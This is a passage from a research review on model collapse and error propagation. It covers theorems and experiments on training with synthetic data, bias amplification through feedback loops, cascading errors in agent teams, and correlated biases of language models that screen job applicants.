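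Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a dataset that grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output. The error of models trained on it grows slowly but without limit, reaching about 5 times E after 100 rounds. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the benefit of accumulation. The original data must stay in the set, along with the outputs of early models, which had drifted less.

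The result depends on the favorable assumptions that the true relationship is linear, so the model can represent it exactly, and that each round adds only random noise with no consistent direction. Under the theorem, the error stays bounded, but it never falls below its starting value because nobody adds real data after the first round.

### An error that more data cannot remove

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much bleaker conclusion, also for linear regression. They suppose that a fixed share p of the training data is synthetic and that it follows a slightly wrong rule. As the dataset grows, the usual errors from noise and small samples shrink, but an additional term remains:

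remaining error ≈ p² × G

G is the error a model would have if it learned only from unlimited synthetic data. To see where the square comes from, suppose the true slope of a line is 1 and the synthetic data follow a slope of 0.9. If 20% of the data are synthetic, the fitted line approaches a slope of 0.98. This slope is off by a fifth of the gap between the true and synthetic slopes, so the squared error is (1/5)², or 4%, of G.

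Dohmatob and colleagues stress that even 1% synthetic data can cause this kind of collapse. That is true if collapse means, as they define it, that larger training sets stop improving the model. But with p = 0.01 the remaining error is only one ten-thousandth of G. It would matter to a developer who had enough good data to make all other errors even smaller, or whose synthetic source was very bad. Giving synthetic examples less weight reduces the remaining error but doesn't eliminate it unless their weight approaches zero. In a simplified model of neural networks, poor synthetic data generally harm larger models more, though the trend can reverse once a model is large enough to fit its training data exactly.

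The two regression results are compatible because they concern different errors. In the accumulation theorem, synthetic data are wrong because an earlier model had too few examples, so more examples per round would shrink the error. In the strong-collapse theorem, the rule that generates the synthetic data differs from the true rule by a fixed amount, however much data there is. The accumulation theorem is also about whether error grows over many rounds, while the strong-collapse theorem is about whether it falls as one training set gets larger.

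Synthetic data can have both problems in practice. A language model that consistently mislabels sarcastic complaints has a fixed gap that generating more labels won't close. But a fixed gap may be too small to notice, or the synthetic data may be useful in ways that linear regression doesn't capture. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of training on a mixture that includes synthetic text doesn't necessarily harm large language models, although the kind of text matters.

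Developers often can't tell which of their data are synthetic. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, return to the normal distribution and let each round add a batch that mixes real and generated samples without marking which are which. All earlier data stay in the pool. They prove that the model converges to the truth exactly when the following sum, taken over all rounds, is infinite:

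(real share of the new batch) × (new batch's share of the whole pool)

Any fixed share of real data, even 1%, is enough to keep the model from degrading. The share can also shrink, as long as it shrinks slowly. With batches of equal size, a share that falls in proportion to 1/r would be too small.

But convergence can be extremely slow. If less than half of each batch is generated, the error falls as fast as it could with real data alone, up to a constant factor. Above half, it falls more slowly. At 90% generated, the equations imply that halving the squared error of the mean takes about 32 times as much data, compared with twice as much for real data alone. So records that separate human from machine data could still be valuable.

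Under the strong-collapse theorem, 1% synthetic data leaves a permanent error because the source of that data never improves. Turgeman and Tirer retrain the model that generates the synthetic data, so its samples improve as it learns from the real ones, and even 99% synthetic data leaves no permanent error. A company that buys labels from an outside vendor is closer to the strong-collapse case if the vendor never learns about the mistakes.

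### The doctor and the nurse

These theorems are about overall error. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) study how a particular bias changes when people post a model's labels online and developers collect them to train the next version.

In a hypothetical dataset of photographs of female healthcare workers, nothing in the images shows whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse, and two-thirds are labelled "nurse". A classifier that maximises accuracy labels every such photograph "nurse", because that is the best guess each time. If the dataset starts with 300 photographs and the model labels and adds another 300, the share labelled "nurse" rises from 67% to 83%. The next model then learns from a dataset with a smaller share of doctors than in the real world.

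A model that instead picked "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time would keep the proportions steady, but only 56% of its labels on these photographs would be right, instead of 67%. Always picking the most likely label is therefore the most accurate way to label a single photograph, but it produces poor training data because it distorts the proportions.

Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *consistently calibrated* if the bias of the model's labels is close to the bias of its training labels. (This is a different property from the calibration of a lender's risk estimates.) The *calibration error* d is the largest expected gap between the two. Suppose each round adds m labels from people and k labels from the current model to all the earlier data. Then, however many rounds pass,

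change in bias ≤ d(m + k)/m

To derive the formula, let b be the extra bias that has built up in the training data. New human labels have none of this bias, while new model labels have at most b + d. The bias stops changing when b equals the average over a new batch, which is k(b + d)/(m + k). Solving this gives b = dk/m. The model adds another d, for a total of d(m + k)/m.

With 80 human labels for every 20 model labels, the limit is 1.25d, or 2.5 percentage points if d is 2 points. With 20 human labels for every 80 model labels, the limit is 5d, or 10 points for the same d. As the human share approaches zero, the limit goes to infinity.

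The theorem assumes that people keep labelling as they did at the start, that the mix of photographs doesn't change, and that d doesn't grow as the dataset does. The first assumption could fail if people accept a model's suggested tag without checking it, since that label would count as human while repeating the model's error.

### Accuracy that rose while bias grew

Taori and Hashimoto tested the bound in three settings. The first used small pictures of animals and vehicles, half of which showed dogs. An image generator produced the pictures because the experiment needed millions. An initial model learned from 50,000 correctly labelled pictures, and each round added 5,000 more. After 90 rounds, the share of pictures that the model labelled "dog" had risen by 0.8 percentage points when the model supplied 80% of the new labels, and by 0.3 points when it supplied half.

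Over the same rounds, average accuracy improved by 1.6% with 80% model labels and by 2.4% with 50%. The training set had grown tenfold, and the benefit of more examples outweighed the harm from wrong labels. A developer who checked only accuracy would have seen steady progress in both cases. When the researchers kept the training set at its original size by sampling it randomly each round, the bias grew more and came closer to the theoretical limit.

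The second setting was visual role-labelling, in which a model names the activity in a photograph and describes the people and objects involved. The experiment used activities in which 60% to 80% of the people were labelled female, averaging about 70%. The first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when models supplied 80% of the labels and 95% when they supplied 50%. In activities where most people were male, the share of "male" predictions rose.

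Here the calibration error was about 20 percentage points, so the bound soon passed 100% and ruled nothing out. The first round of ordinary training caused most of the bias, raising the share from 70% to 90%. Feedback added another 5 to 7 points, though it had little room to add more.

In the third setting, the small language model GPT-2 completed sentences, and 80% of each round's new training examples were its own completions. The researchers compared *nucleus sampling*, which picks each word at random from the likelier ones, with *beam search*, which looks for the most probable sentence overall. They tracked the share of toxic completions and the number of quotation marks, a sign of repetitive text.

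| Measure | Nucleus sampling, first to last round | Beam search, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic completions | 14.5% to 14.5% | 14.5% to 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per completion | 0.4 to 0.6 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

Toxicity fell under beam search because the model was less toxic than its original training data, which had a toxicity rate of 23%, and feedback widened the gap. Feedback can therefore amplify a desirable difference. Quotation marks increased by more than the bound allowed. The bound uses an estimate of d from the first model, and that estimate can be too low. The researchers also had no theoretical reason to expect beam search to be well calibrated.

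In a further test, they trained the model for five times as long, until it had nearly memorised its examples, to make it copy the variety in the data even under beam search. The final number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but the model's *perplexity*, a measure of how badly it predicts new text, rose from 32 to 599, an increase few developers would accept in exchange.

### When a model's own labels help

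Training on a model's own labels can also remove errors. Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, study a task with two classes in which someone has flipped each training label at random with probability p, which is below one half. A model learns from these noisy labels, then replaces all of them with its own predictions. A second model learns from the result. ("Hard" labels are plain yes-or-no answers, without the model's confidence.)

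This works because random label errors partly cancel out. Suppose a message is obviously a complaint but has the wrong label. Most messages like it have the right label, so the first model learns to call such messages complaints and corrects the wrong label. In an illustration with well-separated classes, retraining raised accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. With the same number of examples and the same amount of noise but classes closer together, retraining did not improve accuracy.

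The theorem requires that a straight boundary separates the true classes with a gap between them, that the flips are independent of everything else, and that p is close to one half. The number of examples must also fall within a range, which for 100 features and 45% of labels flipped is about 92,000 to 1 million, ignoring constant factors. With fewer examples, the first model is presumably too inaccurate to correct many labels, and with more, there may be too little left to correct.

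Das and colleagues got better results by keeping only examples where the model's prediction matched the given label. Suppose 60% of the given labels are right, 90% of the predictions are right, and the errors are independent. The label and prediction then agree on 58% of examples, and about 93% of those labels are correct. In reality the errors are not fully independent, because the model learned from the same labels. The method still improved accuracy by 6.4% on an image task and 11.7% on a news task. In both tasks, the researchers had deliberately added label noise to protect privacy. They tested this version but proved no theorem about it.

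Averaging can't recover the answer in the doctor-and-nurse example because the photographs don't contain it, whereas in the complaint example the message contains the answer and only the label is wrong. We also can't expect retraining to fix errors that follow a pattern. If a credit bureau mixes up files mainly for people with common surnames, a model that has access to names could learn the mistake as if it were a fact about those people.

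### Several models that feed one another

When a developer collects text from the web, that text includes the output of many models, and several of those models' developers may be collecting the same text. Two papers from 2026 represent this as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its output.

Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, separate a network into sources that never change and models that retrain every round. An unchanging source can be natural data or a frozen model trained on natural data. They divide each retrained model's error by the error it would have had with the same amount of real data, and say that the model collapses if this ratio grows without limit.

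Under these assumptions, the arrows alone determine which models collapse. A model collapses if no path of arrows leads to it from an unchanging source, or if a model with no such path feeds it, directly or through other models. All other models avoid collapse, including some that never receive real data directly.

In one example, three models train only on one another's outputs, so all three collapse. A fourth trains on real data and the outputs of one of the three. It also collapses, even if most of its training data are real, because the error in the rest grows forever. The earlier theorems about a single model don't predict this, because in that setting a steady supply of real data usually prevents collapse.

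Another example starts with a frozen model that feeds four others, one of which also receives natural data. None of the five collapses. One connection is then added, so that the first model starts training on the second model's output. Those two now form a closed loop with no unchanging source, and the loop feeds every other model, so all five collapse. Freezing a model can therefore break a loop, as well as protect downstream teams from unexpected updates.

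The theorem describes what happens after unlimited rounds of training, and it doesn't predict when collapse will occur. It also assumes that every arrow keeps supplying at least a minimum share of the data and that all the models have the same learning target. Credit scores and tenant scores have different targets, so the theorem doesn't apply to a chain that links them.

In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) study whether models settle down after a small disturbance when each has its own permanent supply of real data, which may differ from the others'. Each model's *amplification factor* measures how strongly a change in the synthetic data it receives can change the model when it retrains. The factor generally rises as synthetic data get more weight relative to real data.

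Suppose two models get all their synthetic data from each other. If their factors are 0.5 and 1.5, a disturbance that passes through both shrinks to at most 75% of its original size, so it eventually dies out. With factors of 0.8 and 1.5, it could grow by 20% on each circuit. For larger networks, Wei and colleagues combine the factors and the strengths of all the arrows in one matrix. The network is stable if the matrix's long-run growth factor, its *spectral radius*, is below 1. A single loop that could amplify disturbances is enough to violate this condition, but the network may still be stable. The result assumes that a steady state exists and that the models start near it.

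Stability has a drawback in this theory, because as models exchange more data, their outputs can become more alike, even if their real data differ. If several employers' screening models were trained on one another's outputs in this way, their errors might become more correlated, which would make systemic exclusion more likely.

### What each theorem assumes

Almost all these theorems assume that a model's output enters the next training set unfiltered. In practice, people delete bad text, publish the pictures they like and correct some labels. Selection can also do harm, as when the lender has no data on the applicants it rejected. Taori and Hashimoto rule that case out by assuming that the model's labels don't affect which items appear later. The table lists the conditions under which each main result holds.

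| Theorem | Fresh real data | Selection of outputs | Number of models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and colleagues | None, and old data are discarded | None | One | Variance goes to zero |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | None, but the original data stay | None | One | Error stays below 1.645 times its first value |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | A fixed share of one growing dataset | None in the basic theorem | One, with a synthetic source that never improves | Error stops falling as data grow |
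| Turgeman and Tirer | Some in every round, unmarked | None | One | Error goes to zero, perhaps very slowly |
| Taori and Hashimoto | m human labels in every round | None | One | Change in bias is at most d(m + k)/m |
| Das and colleagues | None | None in the theorem; agreement filter in the experiments | One, retrained once | Accuracy rises if errors are random and classes well separated |
| Wu, Zhou and Su | Only through paths from unchanging sources | None | Any number | The arrows determine which models collapse |
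| Wei and colleagues | Each model's own supply in every round | None | Any number | Models settle if the network doesn't amplify disturbances |

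## Experiments with systems placed in sequence

Researchers who build a chain themselves know the right answer at every step, so they can count the errors that get through. They can also plant an error and compare the result with an otherwise identical run without it. Their experiments range from three text classifiers in a row to simulated job markets in which 20 employers screen applicants with language models.

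### A filter in front of two classifiers

Ren, Zhao and Sun (2026), in *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection*, built a three-stage system for sorting tweets. The first model decides whether a tweet is offensive. If it is, the second decides whether the offence has an identifiable target, and if so, the third decides whether the target is an individual, a group or something else. A tweet the first model labels inoffensive never reaches the other two. The chain got every stage right for 71.7% of 1,321 tweets.

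Ren and colleagues attribute 19.6% of the errors to the first stage. Better models at the later stages couldn't fix these errors, because the later models either never see the tweet or receive one that shouldn't have reached them. But the figure looks too low. It would mean about 73 of the 374 failures, whereas the first model's reported score on this set of tweets implies more than 200 mistakes. The numbers would fit if 19.6% were a share of all the tweets, which would be about 259 errors, and they might also fit if the researchers counted only the offensive tweets that the filter missed. Either way, most of the failures probably began at the first stage.

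The researchers also trained a single shared model to do all three tasks, and it scored lower than the separate models on each. The gap was 7.1 points out of 100 on the second task and 1.4 points or less on the others. The chain of separate models was three times as large and took 1.67 times as long to run. However, they compared one training run of each design and tested each task only on tweets that belonged at that stage. The comparison suggests that separate models were better at their own tasks, but doesn't show whether the chain as a whole let fewer errors through.

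### Correct steps that start from a wrong result

A filter's mistakes are fairly easy to trace because each tweet passes through at most three models, but data analysis can involve dozens of steps. For *LongDS-Bench*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) turned public data-analysis notebooks into 68 tasks with 2,225 requests in total. Later requests build on earlier ones. For example, an early request might define an active customer, and a request 20 turns later might ask for those customers' average spending. If the model got the definition wrong, its answer is wrong even if it calculates the average correctly. They call this a *cascade error*, meaning that the current step is sound but starts from an incorrect earlier result.

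Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the five models tested, answered 48.45% of requests correctly. Accuracy fell by nearly 47 percentage points between the first tenth of a task and the last, though differences in the difficulty of requests must account for some of that fall. The models correctly answered 44.4% of requests that set up a new analysis, but only 22.2% of those that required returning to an earlier version of an analysis.

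To separate the causes, the researchers had a coding agent classify 3,207 wrong answers. Human reviewers who couldn't see its labels agreed with them on 81.5% of a sample. Cascade errors, use of the wrong version of the analysis, and failure to recall earlier information all came from the length of the task, and together made up 52% to 69% of failures, depending on the model. Cascade errors were the most common of the three, so they accounted for at least about a sixth of all failures.

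Xu and colleagues also wiped the agent's saved variables once during a task but kept the written conversation, so the agent had to rebuild its intermediate results. Accuracy then rose slightly on tasks where the agent had done poorly or moderately well without the wipe, and dropped substantially where it had done well. Wiping the variables can plausibly remove a corrupted result, but it also removes good ones. Some of this pattern would probably appear even if the wipe had no effect, since tasks selected for a bad run tend to go better on a second attempt.

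An early mistake can also affect steps that don't depend on it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested language models on the simple, repeated task of looking up numbers and keeping a running total. The models made more mistakes when the text they were working from still contained their earlier mistakes. Asking them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. Showing them only the most recent turns helped, but that only works when they don't need older information.

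*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) notes that larger models had the same weakness in that experiment, but that letting models reason before each answer removed it. In the paper's own tests, models kept a count by writing it down and reading it back at every step. Inserting extra blocks of text harmed the count far more than the work within each step. The information carried from one step to the next seems to be the fragile part, at least on simple tasks like these.

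### Teams of language-model agents

An *agent* is a language model that can take several steps towards a goal, often using tools. Agents in a team can receive messages from one another. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes: an agent may accept an upstream error, correct it, or replace a correct upstream answer with a wrong one. A test that only plants errors upstream can measure the first two outcomes but reveals little about the third, so it may make the downstream agent look more useful than it is.

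In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) let errors arise naturally in 500 chains of two or three agents, which answered questions on topics such as vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote its own. The researchers split the answers into individual claims and gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). In the three-agent chains, the average score improved from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, but factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

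These results are less contradictory than they look, because the hallucination score depends partly on how closely each claim resembles the facts on a reference list. A true claim that isn't on the list can count as unsupported, so an agent could lower the score by deleting unusual but correct details. The chain may have made the answers more conventional without making them more accurate.

Automated scoring can also mistake a correction for an error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) studied three agents planning a trip, where the booking agent had been told to give details for the wrong destination. When agents reported a teammate's mistake, the automated judge counted the report as a hallucination. A study that relied on such a judge would record an error as spreading when an agent was warning about it.

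Researchers can avoid this problem by looking at final answers, which they can check directly. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave teams of agents questions that required facts from several Wikipedia articles. Using three language models, the study tested six ways of organising a team, including working in sequence, voting and debating. False information was placed either in the input that all the agents shared or in the input to a single agent.

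Shared false information lowered accuracy by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with only about 2 to 4 points when one agent received it. In the worst result reported, the accuracy of a team of densely connected agents fell from 38% to 8%. The largest of the three models started with the highest accuracy but still lost 21 to 33 points when the false information was shared.

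The result probably has the same explanation as the two copied fraud flags, since the agents all read the same false statement. But the experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because the shared condition also put more false information into the system. A cleaner test would compare several agents given different false statements with several agents all given the same one.

Yu and colleagues then tested whether measurements of individual agents could predict how the whole team would respond to an error. They measured how much each agent's input and output changed after a planted error, and combined these measurements along the team's connections. The predictions ranked the experimental conditions well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 between predicted and observed responses. A second method, which related the initial error directly to the final answer, had correlations of 0.36 to 0.58. Across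 ten subject areas, however, correlations for the first method ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, and the predicted size of the effect was sometimes far off.

This result is more encouraging for component testing than the multiplication formula would suggest. An agent's ordinary accuracy doesn't show how it responds to a bad input, but that response can be measured. The measurements also helped find faults. When the researchers disabled one agent, their method identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for picking the agent whose output had changed most. Choosing by largest change often picks out an agent that has only received a bad input.

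*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. It reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked independently and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These figures estimate the extra computational work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. A team's failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's.

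Even that ratio varies widely between tasks. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time and a single agent 34.9%, so the team cut failures by 43%. In a task based on the game Minecraft, using independent agents reduced success from 56.8% to 17.0% and nearly doubled the failures. Inherited errors may not have been the main reason for that drop. The game tasks had only a few necessary steps, and in one example a team assigned separate agents to look up a recipe, check the inventory and make the item, although only the last job was necessary. Since teams and single agents had the same computing budget, unnecessary coordination left less of it for the task.

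### Predictions that change the next model's data

In the experiments so far, one system's output goes directly into another. The connection is less direct in medicine, where a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate, doctors treat the patient, and the hospital records the result. Later models are trained on that record.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, used data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate how one model's correct warnings can mislead the next model. When a model correctly warns that a patient is likely to die and treatment saves them, the record shows someone with dangerous symptoms who survived. If this happens often, a new model trained on these records may learn that the symptoms are harmless. The records contain no false entries,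 but they omit that the patients survived because of the warnings.

The researchers measured *specificity*, the share of patients without the predicted outcome whom a model does not flag. They adjusted the models to catch 90% of the true cases. A mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining on data affected by its own use. Another mortality model, built after the hospital had begun acting on a kidney injury model, lost 8% to 15%. When both kinds of model ran at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

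The ranges are wide because the simulation varied how often doctors followed the warnings and how well the treatments worked. Some of the apparent loss comes from successful warnings, since a patient saved by a warning looks like a false alarm in the data. A hospital that retrained its model on those data could lose a useful warning. To avoid this, it would need to record when staff had acted on a prediction, which ordinary medical records may not include.

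In *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined how a model's errors can enter the medical records used to update it. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis from the model, the hospital may store it as the correct label. An updated model then learns the mistake and can influence more doctors, whose records feed the next update. The risk depends on how much the doctors trust the model.

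### Language models that read résumés written by language models

In hiring, the upstream system may be one the applicant uses. Many people now ask a language model to write or polish a résumé, and an employer may use one to screen it. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether the screening model favours text it wrote itself.

The researchers started with 2,245 real résumés written before language models were widely used. For each one, a language model wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé, at roughly the usual length of human summaries. The model then compared its summary with the original and chose the one it rated stronger. Both summaries described the same person and work history, and the researchers randomised their order.

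Eight of the nine models chose their own summaries more often than the human ones. Because the machine-written summaries might simply have been better, the researchers adjusted for features such as length, vocabulary, tone and similarity to the rest of the résumé. After this adjustment, the five larger models were still 67 to 82 percentage points more likely to choose their own summary than the human one. A gap of 82 points means that a model would choose its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. Two smaller models had gaps of 28 and 11.6 points.

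No adjustment of this kind can account for everything that makes writing good, so the researchers also asked 18 people to judge samples of the pairs. The three models in this comparison tended to choose their own summaries even when the human judges preferred the original. The bias was generally weaker, but still present, when the models revised an existing summary instead of writing a new one.

"Self-preference" may not be the best name for the effect, because the results were much weaker and more mixed when the alternative came from another language model. After adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries by 12 points over GPT-4o's and 15.5 points over Llama 3.3's, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek's summaries over its own. Against the human judgements, no model had a statistically significant preference for itself over another model. Much of the bias against human writing could therefore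 be a general preference for machine-written prose, in which case an applicant might benefit from using a language model even if it isn't the one the employer uses.

The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five candidates, and each candidate appeared twice, once with a human summary and once with a summary by the screening model. The model shortlisted four of the ten résumés. On average, résumés with its own summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human summaries, depending on the occupation. The largest gaps were in business fields such as sales and accounting.

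This effect is large, but much smaller than in the paired test. Two summaries of the same person may differ only in style, so even a slight preference for one style can decide every choice. Style matters less in a pool because the candidates also differ from one another. Real applicants differ far more than two versions of one résumé, so the shortlist simulation is probably the better guide to hiring, though in it, too, every human-written résumé competes with a machine-written version of the same résumé.

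Two remedies reduced the bias. Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a human or an AI wrote the text lowered its preference from 82 to 61 points, and the same instruction lowered Llama 3.3's from 79 to 30. Adding two small models with little preference of their own and taking a majority vote lowered GPT-4o's preference to 30 points and Llama's to 23. Adding two voters that chose at random would also halve the bias, but it would make the screening less accurate, so an employer would want to know whether the vote still picked good candidates before adopting it.

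### Many employers with similar models

An applicant whom one employer's model misjudges may do better elsewhere, unless other employers' models make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often models might share mistakes, using more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions.

For questions that both models in a pair answered wrongly, the researchers measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On one dataset, with 71 models, the average was about 60%, compared with 33% if models chose among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

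Random guessing is a low baseline for shared errors because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two unrelated students might also agree more than a third of the time when both are wrong. A few questions may have the wrong answer marked as correct, so good models that all answered correctly would appear to share an error. The comparison between pairs is more informative because every model faced the same questions. It still suggests that buying from several companies gives less independence than one might expect.

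Shared mistakes also affect grading. When the researchers used one model's answers as the answer key for other models, the grader gave credit for wrong answers that matched its own. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company. The grader also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked them down on questions they got right and it got wrong. A developer who uses these grades to select training data would pass on both kinds of error.

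For the hiring test, 20 language models rated 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, up to 20 firms advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have got no interview. If they had all used the same model, 75% would have got none, because every firm would have interviewed the same people. With 20 different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

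In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) looked for the source of this agreement. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a *base model*. They then train it further to follow instructions and give better answers, which is called *post-training*. The researchers compared the base and post-trained versions of ten models from different companies. For each of 76 occupations, they created ten pairs of candidates from realistic job histories, skills and degrees, and asked the models whom to interview. They varied one candidate's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age.

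A candidate counted as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. The exclusion rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% after post-training. If each model had been equally likely to favour either candidate, independently of the others, the rate would have been about 1%. If all ten had always agreed, it would have been about 50%, because every model would have rejected the same candidate in each pair.

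Because of these limits, the 17.3% here shouldn't be compared with the 20% in the earlier simulation. Bone's candidates had to beat one rival, and they could count as excluded even if one model selected them. In the simulation with 20 firms, applicants had to reach the top quarter, and one interview was enough to avoid being counted as excluded. The two studies point in the same direction, but neither percentage estimates how many people can't find work.

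After post-training, the exclusion rate averaged 20.1% for candidates whose graduation year suggested that they were over 45, and 14.5% for those who appeared to be under 35. Post-training lowered the older candidates' chance of selection by an average of 3.6 percentage points, with declines in eight of the ten models. Changes by race and sex were smaller and depended heavily on one or two models. Tests of one model at several points in its development suggested that the age bias came mainly from *supervised fine-tuning*, the stage in which a model learns from examples of good answers.

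### When a shared ranking might be right

Agreement among good screening systems is not an error in itself, because some applicants aren't qualified for the job and every employer should reject them. Bone and colleagues found some evidence that the models' agreement reflects applicants' qualifications. Qualifications accounted for 9.3% of the variation in the base models' choices and 16.5% after post-training, while the share for race, sex and age barely changed. Most of the increase in agreement was also unrelated to those three traits.

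But the study measured qualifications by how closely the wording of a candidate's profile matched the job advertisement, and had no data on how well the candidates would have done the job. If the models all give too much weight to certain job titles, the result would look much the same. A model can also become better at recognising qualifications while penalising older applicants more, which seems to be what happened here.

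*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also tested an economic reply in a second simulation. Employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill. If they all want the same few people, each of whom can accept only one offer, the other jobs go to applicants further down the employers' list. The simulation had 60 applicants and 30 firms hiring one person each, so at most 30 people could get jobs whichever models the firms used. When all the firms used one model, the people hired got jobs they ranked higher, because the strongest applicants had more offers to choose from.

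This benefit goes to the people who get jobs. The measure of applicants' satisfaction excludes everyone who remains unemployed, so it can improve without helping them. Still, the reply shows that being rejected by every screening model is different from being unable to get a job, because employers keep looking until they fill the post.

In the simulation, a shared ranking also reduced the disadvantage of people who lack the time to send many applications. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about seven times as likely to get a job as someone who applied to one when the firms made random choices, but only about twice as likely when they all used a single model. Among the language-model arrangements, employers got the worst results when they all used one randomly chosen model. They did best with the newest models from different companies, because the greater accuracy of those models mattered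 more than their errors being more alike than those of models chosen at random.

### What landlords do with a score

In *Which Information Matters?* (2022), Wonyoung So asked landlords to assess hypothetical applicants using tenant-screening reports. The landlords gave more weight to the score than to the underlying records, which is consistent with what landlords told TechEquity about their own habits.

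This weakens the safeguard of having a person at the end of the chain. Suppose a report contains an eviction case that the court dismissed, along with a low score based partly on that case. A careful landlord could notice the dismissal and discount the score, but one who looks mainly at the score lets the dismissed case count fully against the applicant. The experiment doesn't show how often real reports contain such a conflict. Landlords may also read more carefully when their own rent is at stake, or less carefully when they have 50 applications to get through.

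### From planted errors to working systems

Planting an error in an experiment shows what happens after an error, but not how often errors occur in practice. Suppose false information in a shared input lowers a team of agents' accuracy by 20 percentage points, which is within the range that Yu and colleagues found. If 2% of real inputs contain such information, the overall loss is 0.4 points. If 30% do, it is 6 points. That percentage is usually harder to measure than the drop in accuracy, because nobody has marked the errors in real inputs in advance.

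Planted errors may also be unusually easy or hard to detect. If a booking agent names the wrong city, the error contradicts the rest of the travel plan, but a credit file that contains a relative's late payment may look normal. Catching the first kind of error is therefore weak evidence that a system would catch the second.

The hiring experiments leave out much of what happens between a model's score and a hiring decision. Their simulated employers advertise one position or choose between two short profiles, and a model makes the choice alone. Real employers may use a model only to order the applications, or may interview people it ranked low. An experiment can establish that two screening models tend to reject the same person, but finding out whether employers turned that person away requires data from real employers.

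Many of the models in the hiring studies are now well behind the best available, and newer ones could behave differently. But progress may not solve the problem. In these experiments, larger models generally had a stronger bias towards their own writing, and more accurate models had more of their mistakes in common.

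## Experiments in which models learn from machine-made data

The collapse theorems describe normal distributions and straight lines. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested the same loop on a language model. They started with OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Its perplexity on such text fell from 115 to 34, meaning that it predicted the text much better. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block. These continuations formed a new dataset of the same size, which they used to train the next model. That model generated its own dataset, and so on up to a ninth generation.

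In one set of runs, later generations trained without any of the original data. The paper reports a performance loss of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which probably means that perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, since the first model was already at 34. In the other set, later generations also trained on a random 10% of the original data, and performance deteriorated only slightly. This second set used ten passes over the data instead of five, so the retained data may not explain the whole difference.

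Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a muddled paragraph on Revival architecture. The fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers used the first model to score the later models' text, more and more of it was highly predictable, which fits the theory that rare cases disappear first. But the later models also made new errors, producing some text that the first would almost never have written.

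The models generated text with beam search, the method that made GPT-2 repetitive in Taori and Hashimoto's experiment. To test whether repetition caused the collapse, Shumailov and colleagues penalised repeated phrases. Performance worsened and perplexity doubled, because the penalty pushed each model towards less suitable wording, which the next model then learned. These runs combined beam search, which narrows the choice of words, with the loss of most or all real data, so they can't show how much each contributed to the collapse.

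### Keeping the old data

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested their accumulation theorem on small language models trained from scratch on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model generated a new collection of the same size, and the next model was trained either on the new stories alone or on all the stories so far. In a third arrangement, the next model was trained only on the latest model's stories, but on enough of them to match the size of the accumulated collection.

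The table shows the results for a model with 9 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Loss measures how badly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

| Training data | Loss in round 1 | Loss in round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All stories so far | 1.82 | 1.74 |
| Latest model's stories only, growing collection | 1.82 | 2.18 |
| Latest model's stories only, fixed size | 1.82 | 2.39 |

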